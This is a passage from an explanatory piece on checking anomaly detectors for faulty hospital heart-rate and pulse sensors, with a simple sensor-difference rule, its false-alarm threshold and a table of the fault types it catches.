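6. Retrain the model with several seeds and check whether the copies disagree more on the altered records than on the originals.
7. Run the detectors on past records from known sensor failures, if the hospital has any.

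A rule that uses only the difference between the sensors is a useful baseline. If the noise is normally distributed, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the rule's threshold at 1.96 × 3, or about 5.9 beats per minute. The table shows how many faults the rule would catch. The frozen-sensor result assumes that a patient's heart rate changes over an hour with a standard deviation of 6 beats per minute.

| Fault in the pulse sensor | Share caught by the rule |
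|---|---|
| Shows another patient's reading | 78% |
| Reads 10 beats too high | 92% |
| Reads 5 beats too high | 38% |
| Frozen for an hour | 38% |

Benchmarks usually break a dependence by shuffling the feature between patients, which corresponds only to the first fault. A hospital that relied on this test alone would expect to catch 78% of faults, but it would catch fewer if most of its faults were frozen sensors.

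The threshold needs the same care, because the rule's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 14% if the sensors in a new ward differ with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 3. Some alarms will also come from working sensors on patients with an irregular heartbeat, because some of their beats are too weak to produce a pulse in the finger and the two rates can therefore differ. Staff would want to know about such a patient, but replacing the sensor would not help.

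Since the hospital knows that these two sensors should agree, the simple rule may be all it needs for them. A general detector is useful for relations that nobody has listed, and the sensor test is a small sample of how it handles them, because it covers only one relation. The hospital could repeat the test with other relations, such as mean blood pressure being roughly one third of the upper reading plus two thirds of the lower. If the best detector for one relation is among the worst for another, the hospital has little reason to trust the ranking for relations it has not tested.
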